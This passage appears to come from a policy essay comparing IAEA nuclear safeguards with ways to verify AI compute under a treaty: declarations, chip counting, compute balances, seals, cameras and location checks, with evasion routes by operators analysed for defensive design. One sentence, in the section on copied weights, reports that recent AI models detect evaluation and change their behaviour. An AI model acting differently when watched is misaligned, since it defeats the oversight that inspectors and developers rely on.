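Inspectors could check much of the declaration against ordinary building plans. If a site has a 100-megawatt grid connection but its declared chips need only 20 megawatts, it may have room to grow or it may have undeclared chips. The network would be harder to check. An inspector who has traced every pipe in a centrifuge hall knows where the gas can go until someone moves a pipe, but an operator can regroup chips by changing the settings of a switch. The declaration would therefore have to cover every layout the cables allow, not just the one in use during the visit.

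The natural choice for a balance area is a group of chips on one fast network, because those chips can work together on one large job. Spare parts and returned chips would need a separate area. The measurement points would include the loading dock, the power feed and the network links that leave the building.

It makes more sense to tie the deadlines for declaring a facility to events, as the modified Code 3.1 does, than to set them a fixed number of days before the chips arrive. Elon Musk's company xAI says it installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in a former factory in Memphis in 122 days in 2024. A deadline of 180 days before the first chips arrived would have fallen before the work began. A company can put off a formal decision to build, so the first notice might be due when it signs a contract for power or orders the chips, whichever is earlier. A second, with the final layout, would be due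 early enough for inspectors to visit before racks fill the halls, and a third, with serial numbers, before the operator starts any large job.

### Many tenants in one building

A reactor has one operator, who knows what the reactor is doing. In a data centre, a property company may own the building and a cloud provider may own the chips, which hundreds of customers may rent by the hour. The provider knows how many chips each customer uses but often not what for. Listing every customer in advance would be impossible, and most are of no interest to inspectors.

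Ansari lists useful records that providers already collect for billing and fraud detection, including chip-hours, chip types, network layout and power draw. A government could also require providers to verify the identity, beneficial owners and stated purpose of any large customer. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which a provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reached set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data.

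But each provider sees only its own customers. A developer could rent 20,000 H100s for a month from each of five providers in turn, moving the weights each time. At the training speed used earlier for that chip, the full run would take about 10²⁶ operations, and no provider would have seen more than about a fifth of them. Somebody has to add the pieces together. The national authority could do this within a country, but the AI inspectorate would have to do it across borders.

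INFCIRC/153 has a similar rule for exports of nuclear material. A state must give notice of any shipment above one effective kilogram, and of smaller shipments to the same country that together exceed that amount within three months. For cloud computing, the period should probably be longer, since a developer could spread a training run over a year. The rule would also have to cover customers who rent chips in bulk and sublet them, or a developer could evade it using a few shell companies.

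### One training run over several sites

Developers already link data centres for training. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across several data centres, and Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had connected new sites in Wisconsin and Georgia to work as one system. In a common arrangement, each site holds a copy of the model, trains it on different data and exchanges the resulting adjustments with the other sites. Ordinary methods require this exchange at every training step, which takes very fast links. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, lets each site take hundreds of steps between exchanges.

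If two sites training a model together exchange weights only every few hours, the traffic between them can be modest, though the training may be somewhat less efficient. A link of 100 gigabits a second would carry the two terabytes of a trillion-weight model in under three minutes, a delay that hardly matters at that interval. An inspector therefore cannot assume that two buildings are working separately just because no exceptionally fast link connects them.

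A declaration of sites therefore has to go with a declaration of runs. The developer would name every site taking part in a large run, and each site's operator would report its share, so that inspectors could compare the two. If a run uses several sites all the time, inspectors could treat them as a single balance area, as INFCIRC/153 already allows for nuclear plants. This works only if every site is declared. No declaration, however detailed, can show that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips, a task that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes from accounting for the use of known data centres.

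### Chips that change or move

A centrifuge plant may keep the same layout for decades, but operators replace AI chips after a few years and can increase a data hall's capacity several-fold by installing a newer model. INFCIRC/153 requires a state to report relevant modifications early enough for inspectors to adjust their procedures. Draft UK government regulations (2026) are more specific. An operator would have to declare any change to a plant's purpose, type, design capacity or maximum inventory, or to the category of nuclear material it holds, when deciding on the change. The operator would then have to send the final design at least 200 days before work starts, and later declare the plant as built.

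Two hundred days' notice is too long for a chip upgrade, and requiring it for every failed processor would create a lot of paperwork. A workable rule might require advance notice when a change would raise a site's computing capacity by, say, a tenth, and a monthly list of serial numbers for routine replacements. The nuclear procedure would need little change to cover larger movements of chips between countries. The exporting state notifies the IAEA, normally at least two weeks before packing the material, and the importing state reports the expected arrival. Inspectors can then verify and seal the shipment, but they may not delay it.

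The essential-equipment rule is also worth copying. If an owner removes the chips from a data hall but keeps the power supply, cooling and cabling, the hall could be used to train models again within weeks of a delivery of new chips. It should stay on the list until inspectors have seen that this equipment has been dismantled too.

### Where to set the threshold

President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, would have required companies to report clusters in a single data centre that had links faster than 100 gigabits a second and were capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. That is about 100,000 H100s at their theoretical peak. The table shows what an operator could do at a site just under this threshold or either of two lower ones, assuming each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The last column gives the number of such sites needed to finish a run of 10²⁶ operations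 in 180 days.

| Threshold, in H100s | Time for 10²⁵ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Undeclared sites needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9½ months | 8 years | About 16 |
| 10,000 | 1 month | 9½ months | 2 |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 1 |

If the rules forbade unapproved runs of 10²⁶ operations, the highest threshold would miss sites that could carry one out. A threshold of 10,000 would catch any single site that could finish such a run within nine months, but not two sites working together. At 1,000, an evader would have to coordinate 16 buildings, each with its own staff and electricity bill. However, the list of declared sites would be much longer and would include universities, drug companies and weather services that have no plans to train a frontier model. If the forbidden run were 10²⁵ operations, all the thresholds would have to be ten times lower to give the same protection.

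The order also covered only chips joined by fast links within one data centre. A rule with those conditions would leave out chips that the owner can rewire later and clusters spread across linked sites. A threshold based on the number of chips would also go out of date quickly, because newer models do several times the work of an H100, so the threshold should be in operations per second. Power is easier to observe from outside, and the European Union already requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use each year, with an exemption for defence. But 500 kilowatts is only enough for about 400 H100s, and that threshold covers many buildings that contain no AI chips.

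AI rules should probably have several tiers rather than a single threshold, as the nuclear rules do for facilities, locations outside facilities and exempt material. Sites with more than 10,000 H100s or the equivalent would file the full declaration, as would any site where a licensed developer trains its largest models. Sites with between 1,000 and 10,000 would give an address, an owner, a general use and a yearly count of chips. Baker and colleagues likewise limit their verification proposals to uses of thousands of chips over several months. Sites with fewer than 1,000 would not file individual declarations, but the state would report an estimated national total for these sites and keep it under an agreed cap. The cap would have to be far higher than its nuclear equivalent, because a large economy has many small users of AI chips, and their combined stock could easily exceed the 16,000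 or so chips that a forbidden run would need.

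## Counting nuclear material and counting compute

A declaration lists what a site should contain, and inspectors then check that it is all there. For nuclear material, they compare what is on site with the site's records. An AI inspectorate could count chips in much the same way. Counting the computation the chips have done is harder, because it leaves no physical stock to count afterwards.

### The material balance

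The operator of a nuclear plant periodically measures all the material in each balance area, usually once a year. Inspectors verify the results and calculate

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

where MUF stands for material unaccounted for. The first three terms give the amount that should be there according to the books. If an area starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, takes in 2,000 kg, sends out 1,900 kg and ends with 597 kg, its MUF is 3 kg. For this purpose shipments include waste and losses such as radioactive decay. If MUF is negative, the area appears to have gained material.

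The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) explains that the meaning of material unaccounted for (MUF) depends on the material's form. Staff at a power reactor can count the fuel assemblies, so MUF should be zero, and any other figure indicates a mistake or a missing assembly. In a bulk plant, the material is a liquid, powder or gas. MUF is hardly ever zero there because every weighing and chemical analysis has some error and powder sticks inside the equipment. Inspectors have to judge whether measurement error could explain the MUF.

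The size of that error varies from plant to plant. The IAEA expects a standard error of 0.2 per cent of the material at an enrichment plant and 1 per cent at a plutonium reprocessing plant, figures it set in the 1970s from operating experience. It expects 4 per cent for scrap in separate storage and 25 per cent for waste.

An operator who wants to steal material can falsify the records, for instance by listing an empty can as full, but inspectors can catch this by measuring the can. The operator can instead keep honest records, let the stolen material show up as material unaccounted for (MUF), and hope that inspectors attribute it to measurement error. Overstating the amount of waste makes MUF look smaller, so inspectors have to verify the waste figures too.

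### Significant quantities and timeliness goals

The IAEA uses the significant quantity (SQ) to decide how much missing material matters. An SQ is roughly the amount from which someone could make one nuclear explosive. It is larger than the amount in the finished weapon because manufacturing wastes some material. The IAEA bases how quickly inspectors must notice missing material on the time a state would need to turn it into metal weapon parts, assuming that the state has already built and tested everything else. The timeliness goals in the table come from the 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary and apply to abrupt diversions, in which a state takes a whole SQ at once.

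| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days from metal, 1 to 3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched below 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

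The IAEA may allow itself more time to detect a diversion in a state for which it has drawn the broader conclusion. The deadline for detecting a gradual diversion is one year after it begins. Some critics think the significant quantities are set too high. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* puts the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium at about eight times what they should be. If that is right, the problem in the next example is about eight times worse.

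### What a 1 per cent error can conceal

Suppose a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it with a standard error of 1 per cent. That error is 80 kg, or ten SQ.

Inspectors who accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm would raise the alarm when MUF exceeds 1.645 standard errors, which is about 132 kg here. A theft of exactly 132 kg would set off the alarm only half the time, because measurement errors are as likely to make the loss look smaller as larger. For the alarm to sound 95 times out of 100, the theft has to be another 1.645 standard errors bigger:

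smallest loss reliably detected = 3.29 × relative error × throughput = 3.29 × 0.01 × 8,000 kg ≈ 263 kg

That is 33 significant quantities (SQ) of 8 kg each. If one SQ were stolen, the alarm would go off about 6 per cent of the time, hardly more often than if nothing were stolen. To detect a theft of that size reliably, the plant would have to measure its plutonium to within 0.03 per cent.

In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published an estimate of this kind for the plant Japan was planning at Rokkasho, which was to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) gives Miller's result as 246 kg, or more than 30 SQ. The formula gives the same figure for a throughput of about 7,500 kg.

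The IAEA's outside advisers recommended a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting the loss of one SQ, with fewer than 5 per cent false alarms. The IAEA acknowledged that it could not meet this standard at large plants and for a time used a looser goal based on the formula above. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, object that the IAEA lowered the standard to match its instruments. The IAEA had dropped the looser goal from its criteria by 1991, and Lyman suspects it did so partly to avoid embarrassment. Its 2022 glossary still listed an expected error of 1 per cent for reprocessing.

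Large discrepancies have occurred. At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, MUF had grown to about 69 kg by 1994. The operator believed that the plutonium was stuck inside the sealed boxes in which staff handled it, but could measure it there only to within about 15 per cent. More than one SQ could therefore have been missing. The operator spent $100 million removing, cleaning and replacing the boxes, and had reduced MUF to below 10 kg by November 1996.

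A broken pipe at the British reprocessing plant Thorp leaked solution containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium. The leak went on for about eight months before the operator's safeguards staff noticed an anomaly in the plant's material accounts in March 2005. A theft might have gone unnoticed for just as long.

### What the IAEA adds at large plants

Miller's figure applies if inspectors draw up one balance a year and have no other information. If they drew up a balance every week, the plant in the example would handle only about 154 kg between balances, the standard error would be about 1.5 kg, and they could reliably detect a sudden loss of about 5 kg. But a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so operators use near-real-time accountancy, in which instruments estimate the material still in the pipes and tanks while the plant runs. *Meeting timeliness requirements in reprocessing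 plants*, an IAEA abstract, dates its use by inspectors to late 1990.

Frequent balances are less effective against slow theft. Someone who took 8 kg over a year would remove about 150 g a week, a tenth of the weekly error. If the weekly errors were independent, they would partly cancel out, and the error for the whole year would be about 11 kg instead of 80. But a badly calibrated tank gives readings that are wrong in the same direction every week, and repeating the measurement does not reduce that error. Lyman adds that Thorp's operator had described its near-real-time system as fully operational in 2001, four years before the system missed the leak.

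*Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger, 2010) describes several other checks that the IAEA added at Rokkasho. Sensors monitor the solution in the tanks, an on-site laboratory analyses samples, and cameras and seals cover places where measuring again would be difficult. Inspectors decided that just under 100 vessels mattered for safeguards and took part in calibrating them. For the most important ones, they observed three complete calibration runs. They also traced critical pipes and laser-scanned the inside of the plant so that they could look for later changes.

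These measures make theft harder but do not make the accounts much more precise. Kuperman and colleagues point out that many parts of a reprocessing plant have too many pipes, valves and pumps for cameras or seals to cover. The IAEA also shares the laboratory with the operator, which creates opportunities for tampering. According to Lyman, the team that developed the system said the most important reason for its success was open cooperation by the state and the operator. An AI inspectorate could not count on such cooperation between rivals.

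### The sampling rule for countable items

Where material comes in separate items, inspectors do not need to measure all of them. The IAEA's sampling rule is

n = N(1 − β^(1/M))

where N is the number of items in all, M is the number missing or altered, β is the accepted chance of missing them all, and n is the number to check, rounded up. If inspectors pick n items at random, each bad item has a chance of about 1 − n/N of escaping, so all M escape with a chance of about (1 − n/N)^M. Setting that equal to β and solving for n gives the rule.

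If a store held 1,000 cans, each with 2 kg of plutonium, a thief would have to empty four of them to get one significant quantity (SQ). The IAEA normally works to a 20, 50 or 90 per cent chance of picking at least one bad item. To reach those levels in this store, inspectors would have to check 55, 160 or 438 cans.

The rule assumes that an inspector who checks a bad item will notice the defect. A simple radiation detector can tell an empty can from a full one. If the thief took a tenth of the plutonium from each of 40 cans instead, inspectors would need to pick only 56 cans for a 90 per cent chance of including a tampered one, but they would have to measure each can much more carefully. IAEA guidance on reprocessing plants therefore separates gross defects, where most of an item's material is missing, from partial defects and from bias defects, where only a very small fraction is missing.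 A sampling plan usually combines many quick checks with a few precise ones.

### Counting chips

Chips in a data centre can be counted individually, so random sampling works well for them. If 1,000 of 100,000 chips are missing, about 300 random checks give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. For the same chance, they need about 2,950 checks if 100 are missing and nearly 26,000 if ten are missing.

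How thorough inspections must be depends on what the missing chips could do. Since 1,000 H100s would need eight years for a run of 10²⁶ operations, inspectors using that threshold need not look for the loss of 100 chips at one site. But small losses at many sites could add up, so inspectors could treat all the declared chips in a country as one population. If there were ten million, and an evader needed 16,000 to finish the run in 180 days, about 1,900 random checks across the country would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the loss.

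Each check has to identify the chip itself, because an operator could sell the working chips and leave broken ones in the racks with copied labels, much as a thief might leave a dummy fuel assembly in place of a real one. Inspectors could guard against this by having each selected chip sign a random number with a secret key built in by the manufacturer, as some recent Nvidia chips can. They would then have to trust the manufacturer, which in a treaty between the United States and China would belong to one of the parties.

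Operators might also borrow chips from another site for the day of the count. The IAEA deals with borrowing by inspecting several plants at the same time or in quick succession. An AI inspectorate could check for borrowing more cheaply by requesting signatures from several data centres within the same few minutes, if it could confirm where each chip was.

### A balance for compute

Knowing that all the chips are present does not tell inspectors what the operator used them for. For that they would need a balance of the work itself:

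unexplained compute = work the chips did − declared training − declared inference − other declared work

Inference means running a finished model, for example to answer customers' questions. All the figures in the following example are illustrative. A site has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second at most. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40 per cent of this:

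100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 10²⁶ operations in 30 days

If inspectors can estimate this total with a standard error of 5 per cent, about 5 × 10²⁴ operations a month, the work of 5,000 chips, could be hidden within that error. At that rate, the developer could complete a forbidden run of 10²⁵ operations in two months, or one of 10²⁶ in 20 months. Under the 3.29 rule, inspectors could reliably detect hidden computation only if it reached about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations in a month.

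An error of 5 per cent may be optimistic. If a developer reports that its chips achieved 38 per cent of their maximum when they achieved 40, it has hidden 5 per cent of the work. The size of the error also depends on the chip. The H100 is close to the chip in the example, at about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, does more than twice as many, so the same building filled with B200s would have more than double the monthly total and error. Newer chips do several times as many operations with 4-bit numbers, which developers increasingly use, as with 16-bit numbers. A treaty that sets a limit in operations would therefore have to specify the precision.

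In one respect compute is easier to account for than plutonium, because the amount inspectors need to detect is a larger share of the annual total. A run of 10²⁶ operations is about 8 per cent of the data centre's annual work, while one SQ is about 0.1 per cent of what the reprocessing plant handles in a year. The 5 per cent error in measuring compute could hide about 0.6 of a forbidden run each year, while the 1 per cent error in measuring plutonium could hide ten bombs' worth. This advantage disappears if the threshold is 10²⁵, or if inspectors have to account for a whole country's compute. A government with five million such chips could hide more than two runs of 10²⁶ operations every month if the errors all ran in the same direction.

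Balances for compute could also be much more frequent than those for nuclear material, because they don't require emptying a plant's pipes. They would need to be more frequent because a trained model is ready to use when the run ends, whereas the IAEA's timeliness goals allow for the time a state needs to turn nuclear material into metal parts for a weapon. With all 100,000 chips, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes a month, so a monthly balance might not reveal it until the day it finished. Daily or weekly balances would give other governments time to object before then.

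### Measuring the work and checking the claims

The simplest instrument is an electricity meter. Ansari accepts that power readings can give a coarse estimate of computing activity, but found no published figures for how often other work would be mistaken for training. Weather simulations, for example, also use a lot of power for a long time. Software that also analyses network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who is trying to disguise the work.

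Counting operations inside the chip would be more direct. The H100 already has counters that do this for debugging, but an operator with access to the chip's firmware might alter them. Ansari reviews two designs that are harder to tamper with. One scatters about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each of which counts down an allowance of work. Together they take up less than 1 per cent of the chip's area. The other puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof case between the chip and the outside world. Ansari cites an estimate that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop these mechanisms, and four more years to get them into enough data centres. A treaty signed in 2027 could not rely on them much before 2033.

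An operation count still does not show what the operations were for. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a way to check this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Each chip would occasionally record a short digital fingerprint of the weights in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of every large run, with the data, the code and copies of the weights at intervals. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to match each one to a declared run. To test the transcript, inspectors would repeat a short part of the training on machines they trusted and check whether they got nearly the same weights. Shavit also wanted governments to track chips from the factory, so that nobody could train on chips that inspectors were unable to sample.

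Sampling fits this scheme well. If an operator used 5,000 of its 100,000 chips for a secret run, a random sample of 60 chips would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The balance could easily miss a diversion of that size, so it makes sense for inspectors to put more effort into spot checks of what particular chips did at particular times than into making the total more exact. But the checks work only if the fingerprints are genuine, and chips did not produce fingerprints in 2023.

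Baker and colleagues combine the two methods. In one of their six proposed verification layers, physically secured computers re-run parts of the declared work to confirm that it is genuine, while power meters and other sensors estimate the total computation that the declared work should account for. Inspectors could fit the sensors to existing data centres. In another layer, devices tap the links between chips and compare the traffic with the declared job.

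Baker and colleagues list several unsolved problems. Researchers cannot yet reliably predict from a job's description how efficiently a cluster should run it or how much power it should draw, so a developer could claim that a job needed 100,000 chips when 95,000 would have been enough. Developers also repeat some calculations on purpose to save memory, and inspectors would need a rule for counting the repeats. Someone could also write code or choose data specifically to fool the re-run. A year later, Ansari still placed proof of training among the least mature of 20 hardware mechanisms.

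### Compute leaves no stock to measure

Inspectors can correct a mistake in plutonium accounts by measuring the stock again, because material they failed to measure in January is still there in February. Compute has no opening or closing stock, because chips cannot store unused operations and used ones are gone. If a compute meter fails for a week, inspectors have to rely on the operator's logs or the chips' own records for that week.

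The nearest nuclear equivalent is the production of plutonium inside a reactor. Nobody can weigh it there, so the operator calculates it from the heat the reactor has produced and the history of each fuel assembly. Such calculations can be inaccurate. By 2003 the Tokai reprocessing plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than it had supposedly received in spent fuel since 1977, a gap of nearly 3 per cent. Japan later attributed most of the difference to waste and radioactive decay, leaving 59 kg unexplained. But inspectors at Tokai could compare the calculation with a later measurement of the dissolved fuel. They would have no comparable check for a finished AI model, because they cannot tell from its weights how much compute went into them.

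### Copied weights and the intangibility objection

Critics such as Afina and Lewis object that AI is software, which inspectors cannot weigh or find traces of. They are right about the model weights themselves. An inventory taken after a theft would show nothing missing, because a thief would copy the weights rather than remove them. The amount of plutonium in a country also limits how many bombs it can make, but nothing similar limits the number of copies of a model, since one copy is enough to make a thousand more.

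Inspectors also cannot test a model the way a laboratory tests plutonium. A mass spectrometer can determine the mix of isotopes in a tiny sample, and being in a laboratory does not change how the sample behaves. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent AI models detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, and that full access to weights and training logs does not solve the problem.

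Belfield's answer, that regulators should watch the training rather than the model, works for a rule about making new models. A balance of compute could support a finding that no licensed developer had carried out a forbidden run, but not a finding about who possesses a model. A state that stole a frontier model's weights would show no unusual use of compute, and could then improve the model with a run far below the threshold. An AI agreement that covered possession would have to depend on security at the developers' sites, which is a separate task from safeguards.

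### How better algorithms shrink the significant quantity

The IAEA's glossary gave the significant quantity of plutonium as 8 kg in both its 2001 and 2022 editions. The compute needed for a model of a given ability, by contrast, falls over time because developers keep finding more efficient methods. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months.

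At the central rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in two years. In just under three years it would take 5 × 10²⁴, and a developer could train it within one month's measurement error at the example site. Developers would reach that point in a little under two years at the faster rate and in about five at the slower rate.

Later work gives some reason to think small secret runs would benefit less than this. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the gains. The earlier estimate implied a 22,000-fold improvement over the period, but at small scale they could account for less than 100-fold. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage grows with the amount of compute. Both studies mainly concern the first stage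 of training, so they may miss recent gains from later stages.

Growth in the largest runs, by contrast, creates pressure to raise thresholds. Ansari reports that the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months, and that some researchers want the European Union to raise its threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations so that it still singles out the most capable models. Whether to raise or lower a threshold depends on its purpose. If governments fear falling behind a rival, they care about the largest run of the day, and the threshold can rise. If they fear a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall as methods improve, and inspectors will have to detect smaller and smaller runs.

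### Deciding which operations count

The formula C ≈ 6 × N × D covers only the first stage of training. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour better attempts. Much of the compute can go into producing these attempts, which looks much like answering customers' queries to an inspector with a power meter or an operation counter.

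Distillation raises a similar problem. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, which gives it some of the large model's ability for a fraction of the compute. If the inspectorate counted all the compute that went into the large model, almost every distilled model would exceed the threshold, but if it counted none, developers could easily avoid the rule by distilling. The recitals of the European Union's AI Act take a middle course by counting the compute used to generate artificial training data along with the training itself. This is difficult to apply when the developer buys the answers as an ordinary customer of another company, because that company's accounts show only a sale.

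At two operations per weight for each token, a model with a trillion active weights would use 2 × 10²⁵ operations to produce ten trillion tokens. If an operator declared all of this as inference for customers but used half of the tokens to train another model, 10²⁵ operations would be misclassified even though the declared total was correct.

Inspectors could compare declared inference with customers' bills and treat any unbilled tokens as training. This would catch crude misreporting, but developers also run models unbilled for their own staff, to write code and do research. They can also make a finished model more capable by letting it work longer on each problem, which adds nothing to its training total. A rule that counts only training would miss this extra computing, but one that counts all inference would cover most of the ordinary business of every large data centre.

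## Keeping track between inspections

An inspector who measures 1,000 cans of plutonium in March doesn't need to measure them all again in June if the inspector can establish that nobody has opened the store since. Inspectors call this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". It saves them time, reduces their radiation exposure and disrupts the plant less. An AI inspectorate would need such a record even more, because computation leaves behind no material to measure later.

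Cameras and seals greatly reduce the work of verifying spent fuel. According to *Nuclear Security Applications of Antineutrino Detectors* (2009), inspectors verify the fuel in a reactor's cooling pond when they check the plant's physical inventory, using a viewer that detects the faint glow the fuel produces in water. After that, they check every three months that the cameras and seals have worked. If the pond has none, they have to verify all the fuel again every three months.

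### Seals, cameras and sensors

The IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025. The most common kind is a metal cap that closes over the ends of a wire threaded through a lid or door. Each cap has a number and random marks on its inner surface, which IAEA staff record before issuing it. Inspectors later replace the seal and take the old one to Vienna, where staff look for damage and compare the marks with the record, because a forged cap would have the wrong marks.

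A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, but does not prevent them from opening it. It works only if the container itself is intact, so inspectors also look for holes and fresh welds. *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019) points out that people can open and reclose seals without detection, and can block or unplug cameras.

Inspectors can check some newer seals on the spot. The IAEA's *Surveying Safeguarded Material 24/7* describes one called COBRA, which has a cable made of many optical fibres. Closing the seal cuts some of the fibres at random, and light shone through the cable then makes a pattern that inspectors photograph and compare on later visits. Electronic seals send pulses of light round a fibre loop and record the time whenever anyone opens it. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) describes a model that sends about eight pulses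 a second, and there is no known way to splice the fibre between pulses. If someone breaks into the housing, the seal erases its secret keys so that the intruder can't use them to sign false records. According to NEI Magazine, researchers at Sandia, a US national laboratory, have been working on a seal to replace the metal cap, and inspectors could check the new seal on site too.

The IAEA's nearly 1,400 cameras take still pictures at intervals from one second to ten minutes or more. The IAEA chooses an interval short enough to get at least two pictures of anyone moving an item, which also show the direction of movement. If a crane needs 20 minutes to lift fuel out of a pond, a picture every five minutes is enough. Software picks out the pictures in which something moved, and inspectors compare these with what the operator reported. Each camera signs its pictures digitally, so inspectors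 would notice if someone replaced them.

The IAEA also uses unattended radiation detectors and other sensors, because a picture of a closed cask does not show whether there is fuel inside. When operators move spent fuel from a pond to dry storage, a neutron detector mounted on the transport cask records the radiation level throughout the journey. It can run for eight weeks on its battery. At enrichment plants, another instrument measures the uranium-235 in a pipe from its gamma rays and calculates the total amount of gas from the pressure and temperature. Dividing the amount of uranium-235 by the total gives the enrichment. Seals and a special paint on the instrument's boxes show any attempt to open them.

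If the state agrees, these devices send encrypted data to the IAEA, which has used remote monitoring since 1997. They also send reports on their own condition, which the IAEA's system collects every night, so technicians can often repair a failing device before it stops recording. Each device keeps a copy of its data in case the link fails.

Where material is hard to remeasure, the IAEA monitors it with two devices that work differently, such as a seal and a camera, so that one fault or trick can't defeat both. If each device has a 2 per cent chance of failing in a given year and the failures are independent, both will fail in only about one year in 2,500. But if the devices share a power supply, one power cut could stop both, so the second device adds much less protection.

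### When a camera fails or a seal breaks

A broken seal does not prove theft, according to the IAEA's glossary. Seals corrode, workers damage them by accident, and an operator may have to cut one in an emergency. If there is a second device and it worked throughout, inspectors may have little to remeasure. Otherwise they have to verify the material itself.

In a pond, inspectors can do this in a few days. It is much harder with a dry storage cask, because the cask typically holds 20 to 30 fuel assemblies behind thick shielding. If its seal fails, the operator has to take it back to a pond and open it. *Verification of spent nuclear fuel in sealed dry storage casks* (Durham, Poulson and colleagues, 2017) reports a test of an alternative on a cask in Idaho that had 18 of its 24 places filled. Detectors on either side of the cask tracked muons, particles that cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere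 and that uranium scatters strongly.

The method could show with high confidence that several assemblies were missing, but the evidence for a single missing assembly was weak, at 2.3 standard errors. The method was also slow. The team collected data for about ten days in each of nine detector arrangements, about three months in all, and wind spoiled part of the results. The IAEA's timeliness goal for plutonium in irradiated fuel is also three months. *Non-intrusive Monitoring of Sealed Microreactor Cores Using Physics-Informed Muon Scattering Tomography* (2026) extends the method to small sealed reactors, so far in simulations.

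Inspectors also need to preserve the evidence when a sensor raises an alarm. Uranium gas in an enrichment plant keeps moving, so the suspect batch may be gone before they arrive. *The Problem with Continuity of Knowledge in Enrichment Plant Process Monitoring* argues that any instrument meant to detect abnormal material should come with a way to contain or monitor it until inspectors can confirm the discrepancy. Without that, inspectors may be unable to tell a false alarm from a successful diversion.

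Some gaps in inspectors' knowledge cannot be filled later. Once a state has filled and closed a deep repository for spent fuel, inspectors cannot realistically measure the fuel again, so they will have to rely on records from before it was buried. Inspectors cannot go back and measure past production either. In June 2022 Iran made the IAEA remove its cameras from workshops that produced centrifuge parts, and the IAEA has since said it cannot restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges Iran made. By contrast, inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after the attacks of June 2025 but could still weigh whatever they regained access to.

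### Sealed servers and chip locations

Inspectors could already put IAEA seals on server cabinets. An intact seal would show that nobody had removed, added or rewired the chips inside, though not what the chips had computed. But data-centre staff often have to open the cabinets. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributed more than half of them to the chips or their memory. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have more than 25 such faults a day, although staff could fix some of them without opening a cabinet. Electronic seals would work best, because an operator can open and close them and they record each time this happens.

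A camera would then have to show what the technician did. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) notes that cameras that meet the IAEA's standard are not sold commercially. It suggests an ordinary security camera instead, but could not confirm whether that model adds the time or location to its pictures. By 2011, the IAEA had searched repeatedly for suitable commercial cameras and found none that would work without expensive changes.

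A stronger option is an enclosure that detects drilling as well as opening. Baker and colleagues list such server enclosures among the things engineers still have to design and manufacture. Ansari argues that governance hardware need not withstand every attack by a state, as long as it leaves evidence of tampering. IAEA seals also only provide evidence of tampering.

Location checks would show that a chip had not left the country. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes them together with a global register of chips. The usual design uses the same signature check as for counting chips, but a trusted server also times the reply. Signals travel about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds or less, the chip is probably no more than 400 km away. An operator can make the chip seem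 further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. The check can often identify the country but not the building.

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had built optional location software for its newest chips. A treaty would have to make this software compulsory and would need servers that all the parties trusted. Even then, an operator who extracted a chip's secret key could have a different machine respond in its place. The checks also would not cover every useful processor. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which reviews chip tracking and other ways to verify an AI agreement, excludes consumer graphics chips and does not settle whether they could be used to break the rules.

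### Limits and taps on the network

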